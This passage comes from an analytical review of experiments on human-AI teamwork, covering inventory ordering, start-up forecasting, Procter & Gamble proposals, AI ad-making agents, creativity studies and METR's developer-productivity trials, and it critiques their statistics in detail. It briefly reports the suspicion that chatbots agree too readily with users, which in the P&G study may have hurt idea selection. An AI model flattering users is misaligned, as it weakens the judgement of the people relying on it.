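These figures are probably too high, because choosing the score with the largest gap also picks up chance differences between the two groups of players. Even if the true distributions were identical, the largest gap would average up to 17 percentage points with about 21 people per group, as in the analysis of a single product, and up to 10 points with the pooled groups of about 62. Some players very likely did gain from working with the model, but the experiment leaves their number quite uncertain.

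### Making the decision and giving guidance

Players scored clearly lower when they guided the model (Mode C) than when they placed the orders, by 0.072 with a standard error of 0.018. Scores in Mode C were also 0.018 below those of the model without guidance, but that difference is small enough to be chance.

Players' guidance was often sensible but imprecise. For the trousers, one player told the model to "make way more generous orders", and for the blazers, another asked for conservative orders in summer. A player in mode B with the same idea could turn it into a number, see what happened, and correct it in the next period. In mode C, the model had to decide how much larger or smaller the orders should be, and the player had to wait four periods to adjust the guidance.

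This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it. Modes B and C differ in who has the final say, how often the person can step in, and whether the person gives a number or a written instruction. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger model, or more frequent and structured guidance, might close the gap or reverse it.

In mode B, people often changed the model's recommended order just after a jump in demand, and in the later periods of the trousers game they consistently ordered more than it recommended. Baek and colleagues think the players had noticed lost orders that the model missed. They conclude that people and models do the same kind of reasoning but make partly different mistakes. The changes fit this account, but they don't show how much of the extra profit came from each kind of correction.

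### Predicting which start-ups would raise money

The forecasting tournament covered 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Forecasters made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, before fundraising closed. All the projects had started after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the results. Forecasters read anonymous summaries of about 500 words that left out how much each project had raised so far. Their task was to rank the projects by the total each would eventually raise. The final totals ran from $10 to $481,926.

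Nineteen language models each made 870 comparisons, judging every pair of projects twice, once in each order. A project's rank depended on how many comparisons it won. The organisers also recruited 346 managers, who made three comparisons each and together produced a single ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on paper and on camera, without AI or a search engine.

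The main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right and about 0 if it is no better than chance.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised |
|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 |
| Average of the 19 models | 0.51 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 |
| Best model and best investor, combined | 0.67 |

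Gemini 2.5 Pro put the more successful project first in 79% of pairs, and the best investor did so in 67%. The model's lead over the managers is clear (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063).

The organisers combined two forecasters by putting their scores on the same scale, adding them with equal weight and ranking the projects again. The best investor and the best model combined did better than the investor alone but worse than the model alone, which is augmentation but not synergy. They found no synergy in any other pairing of a person and a model.

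### Why the investor did not help

For two rankings with equal weight, the combined correlation is approximately:

(r₁ + r₂) ÷ √(2 × (1 + r₁₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two forecasters' correlations with the outcome, and r₁₂ is the correlation between their forecasts. The published results imply an r₁₂ of about 0.58 for the best model and the best investor, since (0.74 + 0.45) ÷ √(2 × 1.58) = 0.67. This is at the top of the range of correlations the organisers report between investors and leading models.

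Equal weights were a poor choice for forecasters of such different skill, but better weights would hardly have helped, because the model's ranking already contained almost all the useful information in the investor's. Given these three correlations, even the ideal weights, chosen with knowledge of the outcome, would have produced a combined correlation of 0.74.

The same formula shows that, with the same level of agreement between investor and model, an equally weighted combination would have matched the model alone if the investor's correlation had been about 0.58. If the investor had been as good as the model, the combined correlation would have been about 0.83. At the investor's actual skill, the combination would have beaten the model if the correlation between the investor's and the model's rankings had been below about 0.29.

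### How large a gain could the tournament have missed?

Thirty projects is a small sample for comparing two rankings that largely agree. The combination scored 0.07 lower than the model, and a rough calculation from the published correlations gives a 90% interval of about −0.19 to 0.05 for this difference. A large gain from pooling is therefore unlikely, but the data don't rule out a gain of up to about 0.05.

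Detecting a gain would have been harder still. The true correlation would have had to rise by about 0.17, from 0.74 to 0.91, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A study of this size would usually miss an improvement of 0.05 or even 0.10.

The comparison with the best model is also rather strict, because nobody knew in advance which of the 19 models would perform best. In a second round with 26 new projects and no human forecasters, Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation fell to about 0.63, while GPT-5, set to reason at length, reached about 0.69. A company choosing a model beforehand should therefore expect somewhat less than 0.74, and an investor might add more to a model that turned out to be mediocre. But the best investor was also identified in hindsight, and a company picking one of the three at random could have chosen the one who scored 0.04.

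Rank correlation may not measure what an investor cares about most, since it counts misordering two failures as much as misordering a failure and a great success. The organisers also added up the money raised by each forecaster's top five projects, as a share of the money raised by the five that raised the most. The managers' combined ranking captured 85%, about as much as the leading models, while the best investor captured 50%. The organisers judged the combinations by rank correlation, so it is unclear whether adding the managers' view to a model's would help pick winners.

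### What could explain the opposite results

The best-supported difference between the two studies is the gap in skill between person and model. In the inventory game, players with the algorithm's advice scored 0.466 and the model 0.482, so each had a good chance of correcting the other. In the tournament, the best investor was far behind the best model. Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments also found that hybrids lost most often when the AI was stronger. But a small gap does not guarantee synergy, and two studies with different tasks, models and measures cannot show how much of the contrast the skill gap explains.

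People and models had nearly the same information in both studies. Players saw a picture of the product as well as the description, but they had no private knowledge of the market, unlike a shop manager who has heard that a competitor is closing. They saw the model's proposal with its reasons, and then the actual demand after every order. This gave them a chance to learn when to trust the model, which Berger and colleagues consider important for synergy. The investors never saw the model's forecasts, and they learned the outcome only after the tournament ended.

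The human's final say is the hardest difference to assess. Players could follow the model in ordinary weeks and overrule it when an order went missing, while the tournament's formula gave the investor's view the same weight on every project. Mode B did better than mode C, which fits the idea that selective control helps, subject to the reservations above. The tournament did not test this idea because no one in it had the final say. An investor who saw Gemini's ranking might have corrected a few serious mistakes, or might have overruled it where it was right, as many doctors did in the kidney trial. To find out, researchers would have to let some forecasters revise the model's ranking and compare their results with a fixed formula's on the same projects.

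## An AI model in place of a human colleague

The experiments described so far compare a person who uses AI with a person or a model working alone. A manager who wants to give an employee help has to choose between a human colleague and a model. Several experiments compare these two kinds of partner, but only one includes people working alone and only one includes a model working alone. They therefore mostly show which partner is better, not whether either kind of team does better than a person or a model alone.

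### One or two professionals, with and without AI

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in June 2026, reports a test of whether AI could do part of a colleague's job. Researchers ran it between May and July 2024 at Procter & Gamble, a large consumer goods company. The 791 participants worked in either research and development (R&D) or commercial roles. They spent a day working online on real problems from their own units, which sold products such as nappies and razors.

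The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in a pair, and with or without AI. Each pair had one R&D specialist and one commercial specialist, who met over Microsoft Teams and submitted a single proposal. The AI was a chat tool built on GPT-4 (GPT-4o in the July workshop), and everyone assigned to use it had an hour of training with it first.

Each person or pair came up with five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Experts in business and technology then rated the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them or whether AI had helped. On average, a proposal received more than three ratings. The table gives quality in standard deviations above the average for a person working alone without AI.

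| Who did the work | Proposals | Quality | Average length | Rated in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 | 381 words | 5.8% |
| Two people | 115 | 0.24 | 412 words | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 886 words | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 925 words | 15.0% |

Comparing the four groups separates the effect of AI from the effect of a colleague and shows whether having one changes the value of the other. The intervals below are rough calculations from the published standard errors.

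| What changed | Effect on quality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One person got AI | 0.37 | 0.17 to 0.58 |
| A pair got AI | 0.15 | −0.10 to 0.40 |
| A person without AI got a colleague | 0.24 | 0.01 to 0.48 |
| A person with AI got a colleague | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.24 |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. The estimated difference was 0.13 in favour of the person with AI (interval −0.09 to 0.35), so a large advantage for the human pair is unlikely. Adding a colleague to a person who already had AI did almost nothing for the average quality of the proposal, although a modest benefit is still possible.

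The researchers think AI replaced part of what a colleague contributes, because it raised quality by 0.37 for individuals but only 0.15 for pairs. They attribute roughly 40% of the individuals' gain to help that pairs could also use and 60% to help that a colleague would otherwise have provided, though they call this split indicative. The difference between the two gains is 0.23, with an interval from about −0.10 to 0.55, so AI may have helped pairs just as much as individuals.

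The comparison between individuals and pairs is also slightly less reliable than the one between AI and no AI, because when one member of a pair didn't turn up, the organisers had the other work alone. About 60% of the individuals came from R&D, compared with exactly half of the people in pairs, and the individuals had been at the company about two years longer. Adjusting for business unit, experience and similar differences raises the estimate for pairs without AI to 0.31 and leaves the estimate for individuals with AI at 0.37, so the two are even closer.

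### The best proposals, per team and per person

Pairs with AI produced the most top-rated proposals, with 19 of their 126 rated that highly, compared with 9 of 154 from individuals without AI. The researchers conclude that AI and teamwork may work particularly well together when a company wants a few exceptional ideas. The evidence that these pairs did better is weaker in the other comparisons, with p-values of 0.061 against individuals with AI and 0.19 against pairs without it.

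This advantage largely disappears if we compare each pair with two people working separately. Suppose the two members of a pair had each worked alone with AI and submitted their own proposals, as in a nominal team. If each proposal had a 7.7% chance of reaching the top tenth, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.923², or about 15%, the same as for a real pair with AI. Without AI, two people working separately would have had about an 11% chance, slightly more than the 9.5% for real pairs. The company would have had to read twice as many proposals, but it could also have used the second one.

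Everyone set aside the same working day. The article does not report how long each group spent on its proposal, so these results would not show any time saved.

### Were the proposals better or just longer?

Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long as the others, and their length could have impressed the judges. The researchers found no relationship between length and quality among proposals written without AI, and correcting for typing errors barely changed the results. These checks help, but the proposals written without AI averaged about 400 words, so they are weak evidence of how judges react to 900. Better evidence comes from an earlier stage of the task, where the five initial ideas were already better on average in the groups with AI.

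People with AI were worse at choosing among those ideas. Pairs without AI picked their own best idea about 50% of the time, while individuals and pairs with AI did so about 37% of the time (choosing at random would give 20%). One possible reason is that a chatbot tends to agree with its user, whereas a colleague may object. People with AI still ended up with better proposals because they had better ideas to choose from.

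AI also supplied some of the expertise that usually comes from another department. R&D specialists working alone without AI proposed solutions that were more technical than those of commercial specialists, but with AI the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. Among employees who seldom worked on new products, AI raised an individual's score by 0.32. Pairing two such employees without AI raised the score by only 0.02, but that estimate is very imprecise (standard error 0.23).

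### Why the experiment cannot test synergy

The experiment shows clear augmentation for individuals. It cannot show synergy because nobody gave GPT-4 the same problems to solve by itself.

The data in the tables above are consistent with either positive or negative synergy for the individuals with AI, who scored 0.37. If GPT-4 alone had scored 0.20 on the same scale, their synergy would have been +0.17. If it had scored 0.60, their synergy would have been −0.23, and the company would have got better proposals by having GPT-4 write them alone.

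The second is plausible, because many participants kept most of what the model wrote. In a substantial share of the final proposals, more than three-quarters of the sentences were nearly identical to the model's output. Participants may have improved that output by asking good questions and rejecting bad suggestions, or they may have added little. It would have helped to settle this if the same judges had also rated a few dozen proposals from GPT-4 alone, mixed in with the others.

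### Making ads with a person or an AI agent

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, compared human and AI partners on a task where both the quantity and quality of work could be measured. In October 2024, 2,234 Americans had 40 minutes to make ads for a think tank's annual report and could win $100 for making many good ones. A program randomly paired each of them with another participant or an AI agent, without telling them which. Of those with an AI partner, 94.5% recognized it as AI, but only 57% of those with a human partner believed the partner was human.

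The agent ran on GPT-4o. Like its human partner, it could see the task, the draft and the chat, send messages, write or change the text, choose an image, and generate a new one with OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Every ten seconds, the program prompted it to decide whether to act. Only people could submit an ad, and in human pairs both partners had to confirm the submission.

The agent in this study was more like a human colleague than the chatbots in most studies, because it could change the work directly without waiting for a request. People working with the agent sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer edits to the text than people working with a human partner, and the agent did about 58% of the writing. More of their messages were about the task, and fewer were social.

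### Output per team and output per person

The 1,258 people with an agent submitted 7,266 ads. The 976 people in human pairs submitted the other 3,758 of the experiment's 11,024. Whether AI raised output depends on what we divide these totals by:

| | Person with an AI agent | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Ads per team | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| Ads per person | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of human work per ad | 6.9 | 10.4 |

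People working with an agent made 50% more ads per person than people in human pairs, which is the figure in Ju and Aral's summary, but 25% fewer ads per team. The two figures differ because a human pair used 80 minutes of human work in each session, while a person with an agent used 40.

Output per person is the relevant measure for an employer who pays by the hour. In 40 minutes, an advertising agency with ten employees could expect about 58 ads if each worked with an agent and 38 if they worked in pairs. Output per team matters to someone waiting for one team to finish a job, and a human pair produced more than a person with an agent.

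Neither measure shows whether the agent made people more productive than they would have been alone, because nobody in the experiment worked alone. The agent helped a little if a person alone can make five such ads in 40 minutes, but if a person can make seven, both kinds of partner slowed people down, the human partner more so. Ju and Aral acknowledge this and point to earlier experiments in which AI raised individual output, but most of those tested chatbots on other tasks.

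The rules probably also widened the gap per person, because two people had to agree before they could submit an ad, while someone with an agent could submit whenever they liked. The approval rule may be realistic, since colleagues often do have to agree, but some of the difference could come from that rule rather than from the agent's abilities.

On the other hand, the figures above leave out 83 sessions, or 14% of the human teams, that Ju and Aral excluded because one partner dropped out. An employer who relies on a second person for real work runs that risk, whereas an agent never drops out.

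### Better text, worse images and similar results in use

A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on seven-point scales. Ads from people working with an agent scored 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 points lower for images than ads from human pairs. The raters said they were about equally likely to click on both kinds of ad.

The choice of judge affected this result. When Ju and Aral had an AI rate the same ads, it also rated the text from people with an agent higher than the pairs' text. Unlike the human raters, it rated their images as highly as the pairs' and their ads as more likely to be clicked. Ju and Aral point out that this is not surprising, since another OpenAI model had helped make those ads. An experiment with only AI judges would have missed the loss in image quality.

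They ran 2,000 of the ads on the social network X in January and February 2025, where users saw them about 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. The two kinds of ad did not differ significantly in how often people clicked, what each click cost or how long people read the report afterwards. People clicked ads made with an agent an estimated 1% less often, with an interval from about 6% less to 4% more.

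Ju and Aral explain this by saying that AI made the text better and the images worse, and that the two effects cancelled out. The data support only part of this explanation. Each extra point of text quality was associated with a 3.5% higher click rate, so the agent's advantage of 0.32 points would correspond to a click rate about 1% higher. At a click rate of 0.14%, that is one or two extra clicks per 100,000 views. But image quality had no detectable effect on clicks and was only weakly linked to the cost per click. A simpler explanation is that the differences in quality were too small to matter much on X.

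The agents also made the ads more alike. Ju and Aral used a language model to turn each ad's text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how far each ad was from the average for its group. Ads made with an agent were clearly closer to their group's average. This could matter to a client who wants to test many different approaches, though it may not to one who needs a single good ad.

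### Which people work well with which agent

Some people may gain more from an AI partner than others, depending on how the AI behaves. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, examined this among the 1,258 people with an agent. A short questionnaire measured participants' Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). For each agent, the program then picked high or low at random for each trait and told the agent to behave accordingly. This gave 32 possible agent personalities and 25 pairings of a human trait with an agent trait.

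Three combinations stood out, all for the worse:

| Person high in | Agent high in | Difference in ad quality |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Conscientiousness | −0.39 standard deviations |
| Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | −0.29 |
| Neuroticism | Conscientiousness | −0.26 |

The first of these numbers means that making the agent conscientious changed ad quality by 0.39 standard deviations less for people with the highest possible extraversion score than for people with the lowest. It does not mean that extraverts' ads were that much worse than other people's. For two people a quarter of the scale apart, the difference would be only about 0.1.

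A few personality pairings improved the text. Extraverts wrote better text with extraverted agents, and both conscientious people and open people did so with conscientious agents. The results do not fit a rule of pairing people with either similar or opposite agents, and Ju and Aral say they could not have fully predicted which pairings would work.

In the three worst combinations, the agent took direction slightly more often and questioned its partner slightly less. That might explain the lower quality, and it fits the suspicion at Procter & Gamble that chatbots agree too readily. Participants did not seem to notice a bad match, since no combination reliably affected how they rated the teamwork.

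I would not yet choose an agent for anyone on this basis.

The personality instructions changed the agents' messages only slightly, by 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations on measures of each trait. The analysis also treats each rating as a separate observation, although the ratings of one person's ads all depend on the same pairing. The margins of error are too small unless they account for this. Ju and Aral corrected for testing many combinations, but only a new experiment can show whether the same three combinations appear again.

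Ju and Aral also estimate that the worst pairing would reduce clicks by about 2.7%. They multiplied its effect on overall quality (0.39) by the 7% rise in clicks that went with a one-standard-deviation rise in text quality. The loss was not measured, and the calculation applies a figure for text to a score that also covers images and likelihood of clicking. Ju and Aral co-founded a company that sells AI personalisation.

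### Creative pairs at Penn State

Psychologists at Penn State compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with an AI chatbot. Partners took turns, so that each contributed about equally. In one task they thought of unusual uses for everyday objects such as a brick or a fork, and in another they wrote stories. McAuliffe (2026) summarises the results in *Q&A*, an interview with two of the researchers for the university's news site.

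On the first task, the winner depends on what we count:

| | Two people | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of uses per object | About 10 | About 12 |
| Originality at first sight | Lower | Higher |
| Originality after allowing for length | No disadvantage | No advantage |
| Variety of ideas | Higher | Lower |

The AI's ideas were about 13 words long, while people's were about three. Length can make an idea seem more original without changing it much. "Doorstop" and "a painted doorstop that keeps the kitchen door open on windy days" are the same use for a brick, but the second sounds more inventive. Once the researchers adjusted for length, the AI's advantage in originality disappeared. The adjustment may go too far, because an unusual idea sometimes needs more words to explain, and some of the extra detail may itself have been creative.

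The difference in variety is harder to dismiss. Human pairs produced more varied ideas, and the difference grew as they went on. People's own ideas, considered without their partner's, were also more varied when the partner was human, so the AI repeating itself was not the only reason. Clin Lai, one of the researchers, suggests that people may have been less engaged when they worked with the AI.

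Roger Beaty, another of the researchers, concludes that working with other people may still produce better ideas. The results support this more clearly when the goal is a wide range of ideas, as it often is in brainstorming, than when the goal is one original idea, since the two kinds of pair were about equal on originality after the adjustment. As with the ads, a human pair also took up two people's time. Human pairs produced about five uses per person for each object, compared with 12 for people with AI.

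The researchers did not test people or the chatbot alone, so a human partner may have made people more inventive, or the chatbot may have made them less inventive.

### Teams of people against teams of models

*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, May 2026) reported what looks like the opposite result. The study compared 114 teams of three or six people with teams of three or six AI models. No team included both people and models. The human teams had up to 12 minutes to agree on one creative solution to each problem, such as reducing plastic waste or dealing with a disease that spreads when people say "sorry". The models discussed the same six problems in text, often for 30 turns or more.

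Five trained judges rated the ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing where they came from. The researchers put both ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplied them to get a creativity score. Teams of models averaged 0.297 and human teams 0.151, a difference of 1.5 standard deviations. Nearly all of the difference came from novelty, where teams of models averaged 0.53 and human teams 0.31. Their ideas were about equally useful (0.58 and 0.57).

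Unlike the other experiments in this section, this one also tested single models, and most of the lead over human teams was already there:

| | GPT-4.1 | o3, low reasoning effort | o3, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| One model | 0.253 | 0.289 | 0.306 |
| Best kind of model team | 0.298 | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Share of the team's lead that one model had | 69% | 71% | 80% |

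Teamwork among the models may contribute even less than this comparison suggests. Hu and colleagues tried many kinds of team and used the best one for each model, which favours teams that scored well by chance. The comparison also included only 30 ideas from each single model, and the single models were not given the same effort as the teams, which a fair test of teamwork requires. Three GPT-4.1 agents that proposed and rated ideas but did not discuss them averaged 0.212, less than one GPT-4.1 working alone.

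The experiment did not test people working alone, so it cannot show whether working together helped or hurt the human teams. Teams of six did no better than teams of three, whether their members were people or models.

### Did the scoring favour the models?

Hu and colleagues took more care than most to stop style from influencing the judges. Before the judging, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite every idea in plain language and in fewer than 100 words, removing jargon and invented brand names. This should have removed much of the advantage that length gave the AI at Penn State. But the ideas could still differ in length, because they had told GPT-4.1 to keep short ones at roughly their original length. A human team that wrote two sentences after a 12-minute conversation could still have looked less inventive than a model that explained how its idea would work.

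GPT-4.1, which rewrote the ideas, was also one of the competitors. Although it followed the same instructions throughout, it might have preserved the point of a model's idea better than that of a hastily written human one. Having judges also rate a sample of the original ideas would show how much the rewriting mattered. The rewriting is unlikely to explain the whole difference, which appeared on all six problems.

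Multiplying the two ratings instead of adding them made little difference to the gap, which was 1.50 standard deviations rather than 1.37. The choice between multiplying and adding matters more for the very best ideas. The 60 ideas with the highest creativity scores (ten for each problem) all came from models, which Hu and colleagues present as further evidence that models are superior. But models produced about 93% of all the ideas, so they would have filled about 56 of the 60 places even if people had been just as creative.

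People produced under 7% of the ideas, but on the separate ratings of novelty and usefulness they had 12 of the 60 most novel ideas (20%) and 15 of the 60 most useful (25%). Their best ideas tended to be either very novel or very useful, while the models' best ideas were fairly strong on both. A company that wanted a finished idea would have done better with the models, but one willing to develop a strange idea further might have found some of its best starting points among the human ideas.

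This makes the conflict with the Penn State study smaller than the headlines suggest. The judges in the later comparison scored ideas one at a time, so a model could do well even if its ideas were similar. The Penn State researchers measured how much the ideas differed from one another, which is where human pairs had their clearest advantage. The two experiments also used different participants and models, and neither tested whether adding one of these models to a human team would improve the team's performance.

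## Software developers with and without AI tools

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI systems, studied programmers doing their own work, whereas most experiments so far have used problems set by researchers. In its first trial, in early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced developers down. A second trial suggested a speed-up, but by then so many developers disliked working without AI that METR (2026) considers the estimate unreliable.

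### The first trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on their project for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

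When allowed to use AI, most of the developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, mainly with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Across 246 tasks, they took 19% longer with AI than without it (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had reduced it by 20%.

The 19% comes from a regression that allows for the difficulty of each task:

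log(time) = constant + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and the effect on time is e^β − 1, so a β of 0.174 means that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Without adjusting for the developers' forecasts, the AI tasks took 34% longer, but the coin flips had assigned slightly harder tasks to that group. The developers had forecast that the AI tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other tasks. They made these forecasts before the coin flips, so adjusting for them cannot hide an effect of the AI.

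Screen recordings and Cursor's usage data suggest some reasons for the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They were slowed more on the kinds of task they knew best. Becker and colleagues think the AI had little to add because the developers had years of experience on their projects, and that it was less reliable because the projects were large (1.1 million lines of code on average) and had unwritten conventions. They think AI might well speed up work on new or unfamiliar code, and that better models might do so even on these projects.

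Sixteen developers is a small sample, and a method that also treats the developers as a random sample gives a somewhat wider interval than 2% to 39%. Because 2% is already close to zero, the slowdown is less certain than the developers' error about how much AI helped them. The 20% saving they believed in is far outside the interval.

### The second trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were becoming common among open-source developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial had 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers came from the first trial, and the 47 new participants worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

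| | Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither estimate from the second trial, on its own, rules out that AI made no difference, but the change since the first trial is somewhat clearer. Tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it in the first trial and 0.82 times as long in the second, a 31% fall in the ratio. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the fall between 5% and 50%. This calculation treats the two trials as independent and ignores any difference between the ten developers who came back and the six who did not.

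The new developers' result is a little surprising, because the explanation for the first trial implies that AI should help more on small and new projects. But the gap between −4% and −18% could easily be due to chance.

### Losses before and after the coin flip

Some developers refused to join the second trial because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. METR thinks developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more than the pay, but both changed at once, so the trial cannot separate their effects. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

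All these losses happened before the remaining tasks were randomly assigned to the two conditions. The comparison was therefore fair for those tasks and developers, but it no longer described everyone's work.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. The average saving is:

(7 × 10% + 3 × 80%) ÷ 10 = 31%

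If the developer withholds the three tasks on which AI helps most, the trial measures a saving of 10%. That figure is correct for the other seven tasks, but recruiting more developers who withhold tasks in the same way would not bring it closer to the 31% saving across all ten.

METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld any tasks, so the share of tasks withheld may be much smaller. Even a small share could matter. If AI saved the new developers 4% of their time on the tasks they submitted and 80% on the one task in ten they withheld, it would save them about 12% overall. The withheld tasks may also be long. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Using AI on one such task saves 18 hours, as much as a 10% saving on 180 one-hour tasks.

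In the first trial, developers badly overestimated how much time AI would save them, but their forecasts did indicate which tasks suited it better. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time, and the slowdown grew as their expectations fell. The tasks developers later chose to withhold were therefore probably ones on which AI helps more than average, even if it helps less than they think. This supports METR's view that its estimates are probably too low for these developers.

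Tasks left unfinished after random assignment are a different problem because they can bias the comparison between working with and without AI. In the second trial, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks.

Suppose each condition gets seven tasks that take an hour by hand and three that take three hours. AI saves 10% on the short tasks and nothing on the long ones:

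| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Seven short tasks | 54 minutes each | 60 minutes each |
| Three long tasks | 180 minutes each | 180 minutes each |
| Average if developers finish everything | 91.8 minutes | 96 minutes |
| Average if they abandon the long tasks without AI | 91.8 minutes | 60 minutes |

The trial would find that tasks take 53% longer with AI, even though the true saving is 4% and AI did not slow anyone down on any task. Adjusting for forecast times, as in the first trial, would correct much of this error, but it would not help if developers abandon the tasks that turn out harder than they forecast. Researchers can introduce the same kind of bias by excluding sessions because of what participants did during them.

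Missed tasks were a minor problem in the first trial, where developers never got to seven of the tasks assigned without AI and six of those assigned with it. The developers who missed none were still 21% slower with AI. Developers also chose to drop 24 tasks, most often because they proved too hard, but Becker and colleagues reviewed these and found no link between dropping a task and being allowed to use AI.

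### Timing people who run several agents

Some developers in the second trial found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they did other work while an agent ran. Suppose a task would take a developer an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes giving instructions, does other work for the 40 minutes it runs, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result. The task still takes an hour from start to finish, but the developer's own working time on it falls by 67%, to 20 minutes.

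If some developers report the time from start to finish and others report only their own working time, the average doesn't measure either one. The two conditions can also affect each other. If a developer works on a task without AI during the 40 minutes an agent is running, interruptions from the agent may make that task take longer. The trial would then count a delay caused by using agents as part of the time needed to work without AI.

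In the first trial, Becker and colleagues checked developers' reports against screen recordings. On the same tasks, the slowdown was 24% based on the reports and 25% based on the length of the recordings. This check works less well when the same hour of video covers two tasks.

METR (2026) tried another approach on its own staff, using transcripts of their sessions with coding agents. It divides the day into 10-minute windows and counts those in which the person typed at least one message. Someone who writes to three agents between 10:00 and 10:10 is counted as working for 10 minutes, whereas adding up the three sessions would give 30. A language model then estimates how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same tasks without AI.

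This prevents double counting, but it measures a whole day's work and does not show how long each task took. If a developer spends half an hour reading an agent's code without typing, that time is not counted as work. The time the work would have taken without AI is also only a model's estimate, and the randomised trials were meant to avoid relying on such estimates.

### Different quality and different tasks

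Time is a good measure only if the finished work is equally good in both conditions. Some developers told METR that the quality of their code or the number of tests they wrote depended on whether they had AI. Suppose a developer fixes a bug by hand in 60 minutes and writes no tests. With AI, the fix takes 55 minutes and includes tests that would have taken another 30 minutes by hand. The trial would record a saving of 8%, but the saving for the same work would be 39%. If developers check AI-written code less carefully than their own, the trial would instead overstate the saving.

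AI can also change which tasks people take on. METR (2026) relates three measures of the gain, using a result from the economics of price indices:

gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

Old tasks are the ones a person would do without AI, and new tasks are the ones they do with it. Suppose a developer used to fix four bugs in an eight-hour day. With AI, each fix takes 1.6 hours instead of 2, so the old day's work takes 6.4 hours, a speedup of 1.25 times. The developer uses the remaining 1.6 hours to build two dashboards, which would have taken 10 hours each by hand. The new day's work, four fixes and two dashboards, would have taken 28 hours without AI, a speedup of 3.5 times. If a dashboard is worth three-quarters of a bug fix, the new day's work is worth 5.5 fixes instead of 4, or about 1.4 times as much.

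METR (2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. Working 3 times as fast means taking 67% less time, a far larger saving than the 4% and 18% in the second trial.

Some of that difference may come from the people and tasks missing from the trial, and some from wishful thinking. METR's staff, who knew how wrong developers had been in the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI.

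### Six ways to redesign the research

METR has proposed six alternatives to its original design. Each deals with some of these problems at the expense of something else:

| Proposal | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | More people agree to work without AI and finish their tasks | Higher cost per hour, and work that may be less like a normal week |
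| The same task for everyone | Nobody can withhold a task | Developers no longer do their own work |
| Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More people refuse to join, and the estimate is less precise |
| Records of ordinary work | Includes people who would refuse to join a trial | The people who use AI may differ from those who don't |
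| Questionnaires | Cheap, and can cover any kind of work | Relies on people's own estimates |
| Tests of agents working alone | Nobody has to work without AI | Shows nothing directly about people who use agents |

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events from 718 firms and compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but output rose by less. After firms adopted agents, colleagues took longer to review new code and sent more of it back for changes. METR's first trial included the time developers spent responding to a review but not the reviewer's time, so it would have missed part of this extra work. However, firms choose when to adopt AI and may make other changes at the same time, so AI may not explain all of these differences.

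### Trials with a fixed task

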